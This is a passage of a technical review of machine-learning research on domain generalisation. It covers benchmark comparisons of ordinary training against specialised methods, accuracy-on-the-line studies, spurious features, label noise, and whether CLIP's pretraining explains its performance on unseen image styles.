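Fishr fell from third place to eighth and sixth, and RSC rose from seventh to second. SWAD was first each time, beating ordinary training by two to three points, while CORAL's lead ranged from 0.1 to 2.1 points. SWAD averages the parameters from an ordinary training run and adds no special loss, so its success is evidence for careful ordinary training, as are the ERM++ results.

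A developer with unlabelled pictures from the new domain might be able to predict which model will do best there. One technique finds a confidence threshold on labelled validation data and uses the share of new pictures above it as the predicted accuracy. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu and colleagues tested ten such techniques on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Most ranked models well on computer-made corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts, so they don't yet solve the problem of choosing settings.

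### WILDS and other field data

Many of DomainBed's datasets don't reflect practical use, since few developers need a classifier to recognise sketches without having trained on any. The WILDS benchmark of Koh and colleagues uses real-world data, including tissue slides, satellite images, product reviews and computer code. Each of its ten datasets tests new domains, changes in the mix of known groups, or both.

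On the tumour slides, some specialised methods did worse than ordinary training and others did much better. Wizwand's *Tumor detection on CAMELYON17-WILDS (test)*, a leaderboard that collects results from papers, lists accuracies of 70.3% for ordinary training, 68.4% for group DRO and 64.2% for IRM. Fish, which matches gradients across domains, has 79.5%, and ARM-BN, which trains a model to adapt to new groups of data, has 87.2%. The order is different on the camera-trap pictures in WILDS, where HyperAI's *Image Classification On Iwildcam2020 Wilds* lists CORAL at 73.3%, group DRO at 72.7%, ordinary training at 71.6% and Fish at 63.2%. Differences of a point or two mean little, because results for the same method vary between papers. For example, ordinary training appears at 70.3%, 70.5% and 73.3% on the tumour slides.

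Pretraining and augmentation led to even higher scores on the tumour slides. In Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, whose newest entries date from July 2024, a vision transformer pretrained without labels leads with 95.4%. The model-based method of Robey and colleagues scores 93.3%, and ordinary training with augmentation designed for this shift scores 92.1%. Developers can gain about 20 points with the ordinary loss if they know what is likely to change between hospitals.

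The top camera-trap results follow a similar pattern. Because a few common species can dominate accuracy, researchers also use macro F1, which scores each species separately and weights them equally. In Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, with entries up to August 2023, ordinary training scores 33.3 in one rerun and 41.4 with a large vision transformer. CORAL combined with another technique scores 34.6. The top entry, a method for fine-tuning large pretrained models, scores 46.

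Choosing training settings is hard here too. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found only a weak correlation between validation and test scores on the camera-trap pictures. It also found that small changes in training settings improved the baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on the satellite images.

Results from phone sensors are similar. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares training objectives for models that recognise what a person is doing. No alternative was significantly better than ordinary training overall, and several were significantly worse in one of the two test settings. ERM++ came closest, with a gain of 0.8 points.

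### Hospital data with an added spurious feature

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, looked for conditions under which specialised methods do help. They compared ordinary training with seven other methods on chest X-rays from four sources and on the records of 30,680 intensive-care patients from different regions of the United States. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

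On the X-rays, ordinary training scored 0.862 across eight diagnoses in data from a hospital outside the United States, and no competing method scored higher. A target-trained reference, which was also trained on that hospital's data, reached 0.900. For pneumonia alone, CORAL scored 0.756 and ordinary training 0.718, but ordinary training had a standard deviation of 0.053, which is larger than the difference between the two scores. On the intensive-care records, where the task was to predict death in hospital, ordinary training scored 0.879 in the unseen region and the target-trained reference 0.878, so there was no gap for a better method to close.

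Zhang and colleagues then made the task harder by adding a false clue to each patient's record. The clue was a copy of the correct label, flipped with a probability that depended on the region. The probability was 0.9 in the test region, so the clue was usually wrong there. The table gives AUROC in the test region, with settings chosen on the training regions.

| Flip probabilities in the three training regions | Ordinary training | Best specialised method |
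|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.305 | 0.400 |
| 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.865 | 0.872 |

The specialised methods helped most when the clue was almost always right in training. Even then, the best of them did worse than guessing and scored far below the 0.879 that ordinary training reached without the clue.

A better way of choosing settings helped much more. When Zhang and colleagues chose them using data from a separate region where the clue was right half the time, the score for ordinary training rose from 0.305 to 0.678, and the best method, IRM, reached 0.733. This requires data from a region where the clue has stopped working, which a developer may not have.

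They also tried a more realistic shift by removing patients until deaths were much more common among men in the training regions and among women in the test region. Ordinary training scored 0.766 and the best specialised method scored 0.782, a difference smaller than the specialised method's standard deviation. When the models could also see the patient's sex, the scores fell to 0.652 and 0.657 respectively.

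### Video, sound and other sensors

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison to models that combine several kinds of input. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, covers nine methods, including ordinary training, on 95 tasks from six datasets. For each method and dataset, they tried the default settings and ten random alternatives, and used held-back training data to choose among them. They trained 7,402 networks in all.

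The table gives average accuracy on three kinds of task. The first is recognising actions from video and audio, either in unfamiliar kitchens or across humans, animals and cartoon characters. The second is identifying motor faults from vibration and sound under new operating conditions. The third is judging whether a speaker's sentiment is positive or negative when the dataset, and sometimes the language, changes. The last column shows the share of the gap between ordinary training and the target-trained reference that the best specialised method closed.

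| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Target-trained reference | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | 59.78% | 64.87% (MBCD) | 71.05% | 45% |
| Human, animal and cartoon actions | 68.93% | 70.95% (MOOSA) | 92.81% | 8% |
| Motor faults | 69.90% | 78.23% (MOOSA) | 99.87% | 28% |
| Sentiment | 65.63% | 66.60% (MOOSA) | 75.22% | 10% |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains as "marginal". That is fair for sentiment, and for the human, animal and cartoon actions, where the lead of two points is about as large as the variation between random seeds. But it understates the gains on kitchen actions and motor faults. MOOSA beat ordinary training by 6.8 to 9.1 points under each of the four motor conditions, so the average lead of 8.3 points does not come from a single outlier.

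However, the table shows whichever method scored best on the test, and a developer has to choose a method before seeing test results. MBCD was first on kitchen actions with video and audio but last on motor faults, slightly below ordinary training. GMP was sixth on kitchen actions and second on motor faults. On sentiment, four of the eight specialised methods did worse than ordinary training.

MOOSA is better evidence for specialised methods because it beat ordinary training on all four tasks. It trains the network on extra puzzles, such as predicting the features of one kind of input from those of another, and balances the influence of each kind. Two other methods, CMRF and JAT, also beat ordinary training on all four, though sometimes by less than a point. But when Dong and colleagues replaced the convolutional networks with transformers on the two action tasks, MOOSA scored about one point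 lower than ordinary training on both.

Adding training domains helped more than changing the method. Ordinary training on two kitchens instead of one raised accuracy by 8.5 points, while switching to MBCD raised it by 5.1 points. On motor faults, training on three conditions instead of one raised accuracy from 42.6% to 69.9%. Extra domains also bring more data, so some of these gains may come from the amount of data rather than its variety.

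### Replies from the defenders

A specialised method with several settings of its own needs a longer search than ordinary training does, so benchmarks that run only ten or twenty random trials may miss its best combination. Dong and colleagues answer that a short search handicaps every method equally, but this overlooks the extra settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz have a better answer to the objection, as they found that running more than 20 trials did not significantly improve their results. In Colored MNIST the search had already found good settings for IRM, but they were difficult to recognise without test data, and a larger search would not solve that problem.

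The objection that averages hide gains has more support. In DomainBed, almost every method scores the same on the two digit datasets when settings are chosen using held-back training data, which dilutes any improvement elsewhere. On the other five datasets, CORAL's lead over ordinary training grows from 0.9 to 1.3 points, and on OfficeHome it is 2.2 points, with standard errors of 0.3. The eight-point gain on motor faults would also be much less visible in an average over all the MMDG-Bench tasks. Averages can also exaggerate losses. IRM trails ordinary training by 1.2 points overall, mostly because of a seven-point deficit on DomainNet. Specialised methods therefore bring real gains in some cases, but nobody has shown how to predict which ones.

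A third objection is that the datasets are unsuitable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubt that most of them reflect realistic situations, and note that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could collect some labelled cartoons. Zhu and colleagues add that ordinary training is hard to beat when one classifier can be right in every domain, as on PACS. Other critics say that common benchmarks lack harmful spurious features. The intensive-care records support the objection, because specialised methods had no gap to close there until Zhang and colleagues added a false clue. But specialised methods can gain little even when the gap is large. On the human, animal and cartoon actions, ordinary training was 24 points below the target-trained reference, and the best specialised method recovered only two of those points.

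## Do the benchmarks contain the shifts that matter?

Researchers can compare many models to test the complaint that common benchmarks lack harmful spurious features. If a benchmark penalises reliance on such features, some models that do well on familiar data should do badly on new data, because part of their accuracy came from features that no longer predict the right answer.

### Accuracy on the line

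Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, made this comparison with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from its training distribution and on shifted data, and plotted one against the other. They also stretched both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which maps 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2. For many shifts, the points then lay close to a straight line:

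$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + b$$

The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in (stretched) OOD accuracy that the line explains.

| Training data | Shifted data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a later re-creation | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst region, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
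| Camera traps, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

The tumour slides were the clearest exception. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% on slides from the unseen hospital. The spread remained wide even after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise was another exception, but the fit rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the images.

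Where OOD accuracy rises linearly with in-distribution accuracy, building a more accurate model seems to be the best way to prepare for new data. Miller and colleagues conclude that improving in-distribution accuracy reliably improves OOD accuracy, though they leave open whether this is the best approach. The linear relationship would also help explain why ordinary training is so hard to beat.

In their theoretical model, each class follows a normal distribution around its own mean. The shift multiplies the means by $\alpha$ and the standard deviation by $\gamma$, and also moves the means in a random direction. With many input dimensions, that direction is almost perpendicular to any given linear model's weights, so the movement hardly affects accuracy and the line has slope $\alpha/\gamma$. If $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, a model with 84.1% accuracy falls to 75.8% and one with 97.7% falls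 to 91.9%, so the better model stays ahead.

This result holds only if the direction of the shift doesn't depend on the models. Miller and colleagues note that the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. A shift that breaks a popular shortcut has a similar effect without an adversary, because it changes features that many models use.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that in-distribution and OOD accuracy can be inversely related on real-world benchmarks, and that a bias in earlier studies could have hidden this. The inverse pattern appeared when they compared a more diverse set of models.

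### When a shift exposes a spurious feature

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that benchmarks showing accuracy on the line are misspecified for testing robustness to spurious features. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on such features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold.

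An earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition in words. In the new domain, the link between the spurious feature and the label must reverse or become weak enough relative to the noise.

A small example shows what "sufficiently" means. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A stable feature has mean $y$ and variance 1 in every domain. A spurious feature has mean $my$ and variance 1, where $m=1$ in training but can change in other domains. The noise in the two features is independent. One model predicts $y$ from the sign of the stable feature, and its accuracy is $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%, in every domain. Another predicts $y$ from the sign of the sum of both features, and its accuracy is $\Phi\big((1+m)/\sqrt2\big)$.

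| Strength of the spurious link, $m$ | Stable feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.6 | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 80.2% |
| −1 | 84.1% | 50.0% |

At $m=0.6$, the spurious link has weakened by 40%, but the model that uses it would still score higher on a benchmark with this shift, and the benchmark would show accuracy on the line. The other model does better only when $m$ falls below $\sqrt2-1$, about 0.41.

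Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found accuracy on the line in most of them, so most failed the audit. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the failures included several widely used image datasets, and that the researchers also found spurious correlations to be a concern in Civil Comments, a text dataset. The reversed domain of Colored MNIST meets the condition by design. Their paper also lists the few datasets that pass, and recommends looking for more in natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

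Harmful shifts occur in practice. Stanford HAI describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays, many of which showed a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube after the diagnosis, so a model that relies on the tube can miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

But a benchmark is "misspecified" only for a particular purpose. If the background stays informative, as in the earlier example of animals photographed in their natural habitats, ignoring it lowers accuracy, and a benchmark is right to reward using it. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that the relation between non-causal features and the label changed very little in the datasets Nastl and Hardt had examined in 2024. The dispute is therefore partly about how often harmful shifts happen, which cannot be determined from a benchmark that lacks them.

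### Subsets that reverse the line

A dataset can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. Suppose three models classify six daytime pictures and four night pictures from a new camera.

| Model | Accuracy on familiar data | Daytime pictures right | Night pictures right | All ten pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
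| A | 70% | 2 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 50% |
| B | 80% | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 60% |
| C | 90% | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 70% |

The overall scores rise with accuracy on familiar data, but the scores on night pictures fall from 75% to 25%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such subsets without labels like "night":

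1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training domains and measure their in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record whether each model $i$ classifies each OOD example $j$ correctly ($Z_{ij}=1$) or not ($Z_{ij}=0$).
3. Give each example a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, so that model $i$ has a weighted accuracy of $\sum_j s_jZ_{ij}/\sum_j s_j$.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and this weighted accuracy as low as possible.

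For a target subset size $S$, the objective is

$$\min_{s}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\,\mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\mathrm{OOD}}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

where both accuracies are on the probit scale. The penalty keeps the total weight near $S$. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
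| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Civil Comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the X-ray task of detecting whether a patient had any abnormal finding, the correlation was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on the subset. On PACS, the trend reversed only on a small subset, which fits the view that a new drawing style mostly tests something other than spurious features.

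Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count any correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line. This threshold is much looser than the near-perfect fits in the earlier work, which may be why they report accuracy on the line for the full tumour data, where Miller and colleagues found no precise trend.

Some of the subsets have recognisable visual differences from the rest of the data. In the camera-trap data, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while those left out included bobcats in daylight at the centre of the picture, as in training. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients had a certain group of pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs), compared with 61% overall. The share with medical support devices also differed significantly. The differences in the X-ray data are modest, so they describe that subset only loosely.

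An attempt to have language models describe the subsets was less successful. For VLCS, a dataset of everyday photographs, one suggested description was "x-ray or radiographic".

### Would a search always find such a subset?

A search through tens of thousands of examples might collect those that weak models got right by luck. To guard against this, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose each subset using one group of models and measured the correlation on other models. The second group should not make the same lucky guesses as the first.

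The two groups might still share quirks if both contain similar networks. In a further test on the X-rays, the researchers put each family of networks, such as ResNets, in only one group. The negative correlation weakened but did not disappear. Random subsets kept the positive correlation of the full data, and subsets of the most often misclassified examples had a correlation near zero. Searches for different subset sizes also selected more of the same examples than chance would explain.

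These checks make pure luck an unlikely explanation. But the researchers split the models, not the examples, so the reported correlations come from the same pictures the search selected. A stronger test would learn a rule from half of the pictures and use it to find a similar subset in the other half. Without a rule that passes this test, a hospital knows that the ranking of models reversed on many past X-rays, but not which future patients it will reverse for.

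Wrong test labels could also produce a negative correlation that carries over to new models. In a two-class task, a model that is right 90% of the time scores about 10% on mislabelled examples, while one that is right 70% of the time scores about 30%, because the more accurate model gives the true answer more often. The researchers take the near-zero correlation among the most misclassified examples as evidence that they have not confused spurious features with label noise. However, those examples may mostly be ones that nearly every model gets wrong for other reasons. The subsets are strong evidence that averages hide systematic failures, but weaker evidence that spurious features cause all of them.

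### Noise in the training labels

Wrong labels in the training data can reverse the relationship between in-distribution and OOD accuracy across a whole test set. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST until the networks fitted every label, including the wrong ones, then tested them on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and label. With little label noise in training, in-distribution and OOD accuracy rose together. With more noise, OOD accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose.

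They found the same with more than 400 models on satellite images, after adding a spurious link between region and label.

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Perfect | Positive |
| Noisy | Perfect | Negative |
| Noisy | Imperfect | Positive, but weaker |

To fit a wrong label, a model has to use details that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose a linear model puts a weight of size 0.01 on each of 1,000 irrelevant features that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. On familiar data, their effects mostly cancel and typically change the score by about 0.3. If a shift moves each feature by 0.2 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by $1000\times0.01\times0.2=2$, which is enough to overturn a correct prediction with a score of 1. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,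 the chance of such an error grows with the number of irrelevant features the model uses.

More data may not help. In their linear simulation, a larger training set always raised in-distribution accuracy, but it lowered OOD accuracy when some labels were wrong, because the model memorised more wrong labels. Developers with noisy labels therefore have a reason to use early stopping and stronger regularisation, which can prevent the model from fitting the training data perfectly. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low) also finds that label noise makes ordinary training more vulnerable to spurious features. It finds that specialised methods have some built-in resistance to label noise, an advantage that benchmarks with clean labels would not show.

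### Benchmarks that disagree

The best method can differ between benchmarks, even when they all have known spurious features. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared worst-group accuracies from *Change is Hard*, which tested 22 methods. Results on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated, and retraining the last layer was the best method on Waterbirds but the second-worst on NICO++.

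They propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank the methods similarly. To measure how similar two problems are, they train one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on small groups, and compare how well each predicts the labels $Y$ of the worst group from its inputs $X$:

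$$K=\log\frac{P(Y\mid X,\ \text{reweighted model})}{P(Y\mid X,\ \text{ordinary model})}$$

A high $K$ means the spurious feature causes much of the difficulty. The two spreads in the table are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows how quickly a benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in $K$ grows, and a valid benchmark should have a clearly positive value. Citybirds is Bell and colleagues' version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds.

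| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| Civil Comments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |

ImageNetBG, which varies the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures, fails all three requirements, and MultiNLI fails the third. NICO++ has a $K$ of −0.47, so spurious features are probably not its main difficulty. This agrees with *NICO++* (2023), which measured less concept shift and more covariate shift in the dataset than in eight others. Results on Waterbirds and NICO++ therefore differ at least partly because the two datasets test different things, much as Ye and colleagues found for correlation shift and diversity shift.

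The top-ranked method can change even between nearly identical benchmarks. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, a method called LISA came first on Waterbirds and simple reweighting came first on Citybirds, although both benchmarks have the same $K$. Across eleven benchmarks, eight different methods came first.

### Choosing a benchmark for a purpose

Bell and colleagues advise developers to estimate $K$ on their own data and trust the benchmark whose $K$ is closest. This is more informative than an average over all benchmarks, but it requires group labels.

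The near-ties in DomainBed suggest that ordinary training is a reasonable choice for a developer who expects new drawing styles or cameras. They give little reassurance to a hospital worried that its model relies on chest tubes, because a model can score well on most of DomainBed's datasets while using a shortcut. The hospital would learn more by testing the model on X-rays of untreated patients. A method that wins on Waterbirds can reduce reliance on a known feature when the data include examples without the usual link between that feature and the label, which is different from recognising birds in an unfamiliar style.

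## Does broad pretraining reach domains it has not seen?

A benchmark of sketches tests generalisation to a new style only if the model has not already trained on sketches. Networks trained on ImageNet nearly meet this condition, because ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs. CLIP and its successors were trained on images from the web, which include many drawings, cartoons and clip art. Their high scores on ImageNet Sketch could mean that they generalise well, or only that they saw similar images in training. Yu and colleagues raised a similar concern about ImageNet weights, but with web data it applies to almost every style.

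Pretraining data can overlap with a test set through sample contamination, where the data include copies or near-copies of the test images, or domain contamination, where they include other images from the same domain, such as sketches of different objects. Most of the experiments below use LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, or a version with near-duplicates removed, which has about 200 million.

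### Removing the images closest to the test

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) compared images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP feature vectors. They found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet Sketch pictures, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches, compared with 35% of the sketches that had no close counterpart.

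Sketches of common subjects may simply be easier, so this difference does not show that the similar images caused the higher accuracy. To find out, the researchers removed them and trained CLIP again:

1. For each test sketch, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
2. Remove every LAION image that is even more similar to the sketch.
3. Train a new CLIP model on the remaining images, together with ImageNet's training images.

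For example, if the ImageNet image closest to a test sketch has a similarity of 0.6, all LAION images with a similarity to that sketch above 0.6 are removed. The remaining LAION images are then no closer to any test sketch than the closest ImageNet image is.

This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images and lowered accuracy on ImageNet Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. The same procedure for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Models trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to reach about 14% on the sketches. The similar images therefore accounted for only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point lead over such models.

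However, the procedure left many sketches in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, it removed similar sketches of dogs but not sketches of other animals, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged.

### Removing a whole style

Several of the same researchers then removed the style itself. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand. They called an image natural if it kept fine texture, as photographs do, and a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. A third label covered ambiguous cases. They trained classifiers on most of these labels and chose a threshold at which 98% of the validation images assigned to a class belonged to it.

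This produced the datasets LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The researchers also ran the classifiers on the earlier study's pruned data and found that at least 6.4% of it, about 12 million images, still consisted of renditions. In several standard test sets, at least 5% of the images came from the wrong domain, so the researchers cleaned those sets too.

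They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained with them. This ratio stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so there was no sign that more photographs would close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

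The experiment is strong evidence that CLIP's scores on drawings depend on drawings in its training data. The strict filter also discarded the ambiguous images, which might have reduced variety in other ways, but the last row shows that adding renditions was enough to restore the accuracy. The 17.8% figure may even be too high, because only 95% of the images classified as natural in a separate test sample were natural. LAION-Natural may therefore contain almost three million images of other kinds.

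Not all of CLIP's generalisation is an illusion. Random guessing would score below 1% on these tests, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. On the photograph datasets ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2, the model trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. Drawings in the training data therefore do not explain CLIP's robustness to unusual angles and backgrounds, though web photographs may include many examples of both.

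### Learning from other styles

Real pretraining data contain many styles, so a more realistic question is whether training on many styles helps with one that is missing. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They combined a base set of mostly photographs with pictures from DomainNet and controlled which styles and classes appeared. They kept the training sets similar in size and always tested on the same classes. The table gives accuracy on sketches.

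| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes not in the test | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of the test classes | 44.3% |

Clip art, paintings and other styles closed about 43% of the gap between the first row and the last. This is direct evidence that variety helps with an unseen style. Fang and colleagues could not isolate this effect because they compared whole collections. But the benefit depends on which styles are present. None of the mixtures worked for Quickdraw, a set of very simple line drawings. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to a lack of features that the network could share between these drawings and other pictures.

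Surprisingly, sketches of other objects lowered accuracy slightly (third row). The model still had to choose among all the DomainNet classes, and it may have learned that a sketch always shows one of the classes it had seen as sketches. To test this, the researchers replaced these sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. This helps to reconcile the two LAION studies, because sketches of other subjects can teach a model to recognise a sketch of a dog.

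CLIP can also recombine familiar objects. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) searched for images of objects that never occurred together in pretraining. They could accurately predict CLIP's performance on these images from how often each object had appeared separately. Such a model needs experience with the individual objects, but not with every combination of them.

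### Distortions that are rare on the web

ImageNet-C's corruptions have become less useful for testing new models because noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures are common online. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that web datasets are unlikely to contain. One rebuilds the picture from small tiles that are themselves pictures, and another turns it into bent vertical lines. The model has to sort the distorted pictures into 16 broad classes.

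A large transformer with CLIP pretraining and further training on ImageNet scored 99.8% on undistorted pictures but averaged 57% over the six distortions. After fine-tuning on pictures with these distortions, it averaged 88%, so the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify most of them. Accuracy was lowest when patches of other images covered the picture, at 24.6% before fine-tuning and 67.4% after.

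Li and colleagues also tested 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best models roughly matched the best person on three of the distortions and did much better on the other three. These results count against the view that recent models succeed only on changes they were trained on. But the objects and underlying photographs were familiar, and the researchers suspect that the models used clues in the background. A model can therefore beat people on this test and still do far worse than it would after training on the new condition.

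### Splitting the benchmarks by image-text match

Domain generalisation methods now often start from CLIP, so their scores may owe more to its pretraining than to what they learn from the training domains. Teterwak and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*. They used an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M. Before any fine-tuning, they gave each test image $I$ with correct class $c$ a match score:

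$$s(I,c)=\frac{u(I)\cdot t(c)}{\|u(I)\|\,\|t(c)\|}$$

Here $u(I)$ and $t(c)$ are CLIP's vectors for the image and for the text "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The score is high when the pretrained model already links the image to its label.

They applied it to the five photographic and drawn datasets in DomainBed:

1. Discard images with scores below 0.15, because many of them had wrong labels. Among the images they checked with scores between 0.10 and 0.15, about a third of those from DomainNet and from the camera traps were mislabelled.
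2. Discard images with scores above 0.4, which often contained the class name as written text.
3. Put images with scores of at least 0.21 in DomainBed-IP (in-pretraining) and the rest in DomainBed-OOP (out-of-pretraining).

They chose 0.21 because accuracy after fine-tuning began to rise sharply around that value. The names are somewhat misleading, since a low score does not show that similar images were missing from pretraining. The researchers even found exact copies of some test images in LAION.

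They trained every method on the full training domains and split only the test images. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets.

| Method | Well matched (IP) | Poorly matched (OOP) | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| Parameter averaging | 79.8% | 53.0% | 73.6% |
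| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% | 75.0% |
| MIRO with parameter averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Target-trained reference | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

CLIPood was the best method overall, but on the poorly matched images it did no better than a combination of older methods. All the methods were much less accurate on these images.

The match score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning better than similarity to the nearest LAION image did. When Teterwak and colleagues split the images by that similarity, accuracy on PACS was 97.2% for the more similar images and 95.6% for the others, but on VLCS the less similar images had higher accuracy. CLIP classifies images by comparing the same vectors that define the match score, so the score was bound to predict accuracy before fine-tuning. It is more informative that the score still predicted accuracy after fine-tuning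 on several other domains.

### Do the methods only exploit pretraining?

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretrained features and fail to learn new general ones. Alternatively, images with low match scores may be hard for any model. Even the target-trained reference was 15 points less accurate on the poorly matched images, compared with 28 points for CLIPood, so difficulty could account for about half of CLIPood's drop.

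These images might be harder for several reasons. The labelled object tends to be smaller, and other things often dominate the scene, such as historic buildings in pictures labelled "car". Some labels are also still wrong. Among the images they checked with scores between 0.15 and 0.20, the researchers found errors in 11% of those from DomainNet, 12% from OfficeHome and 23% from the camera traps.

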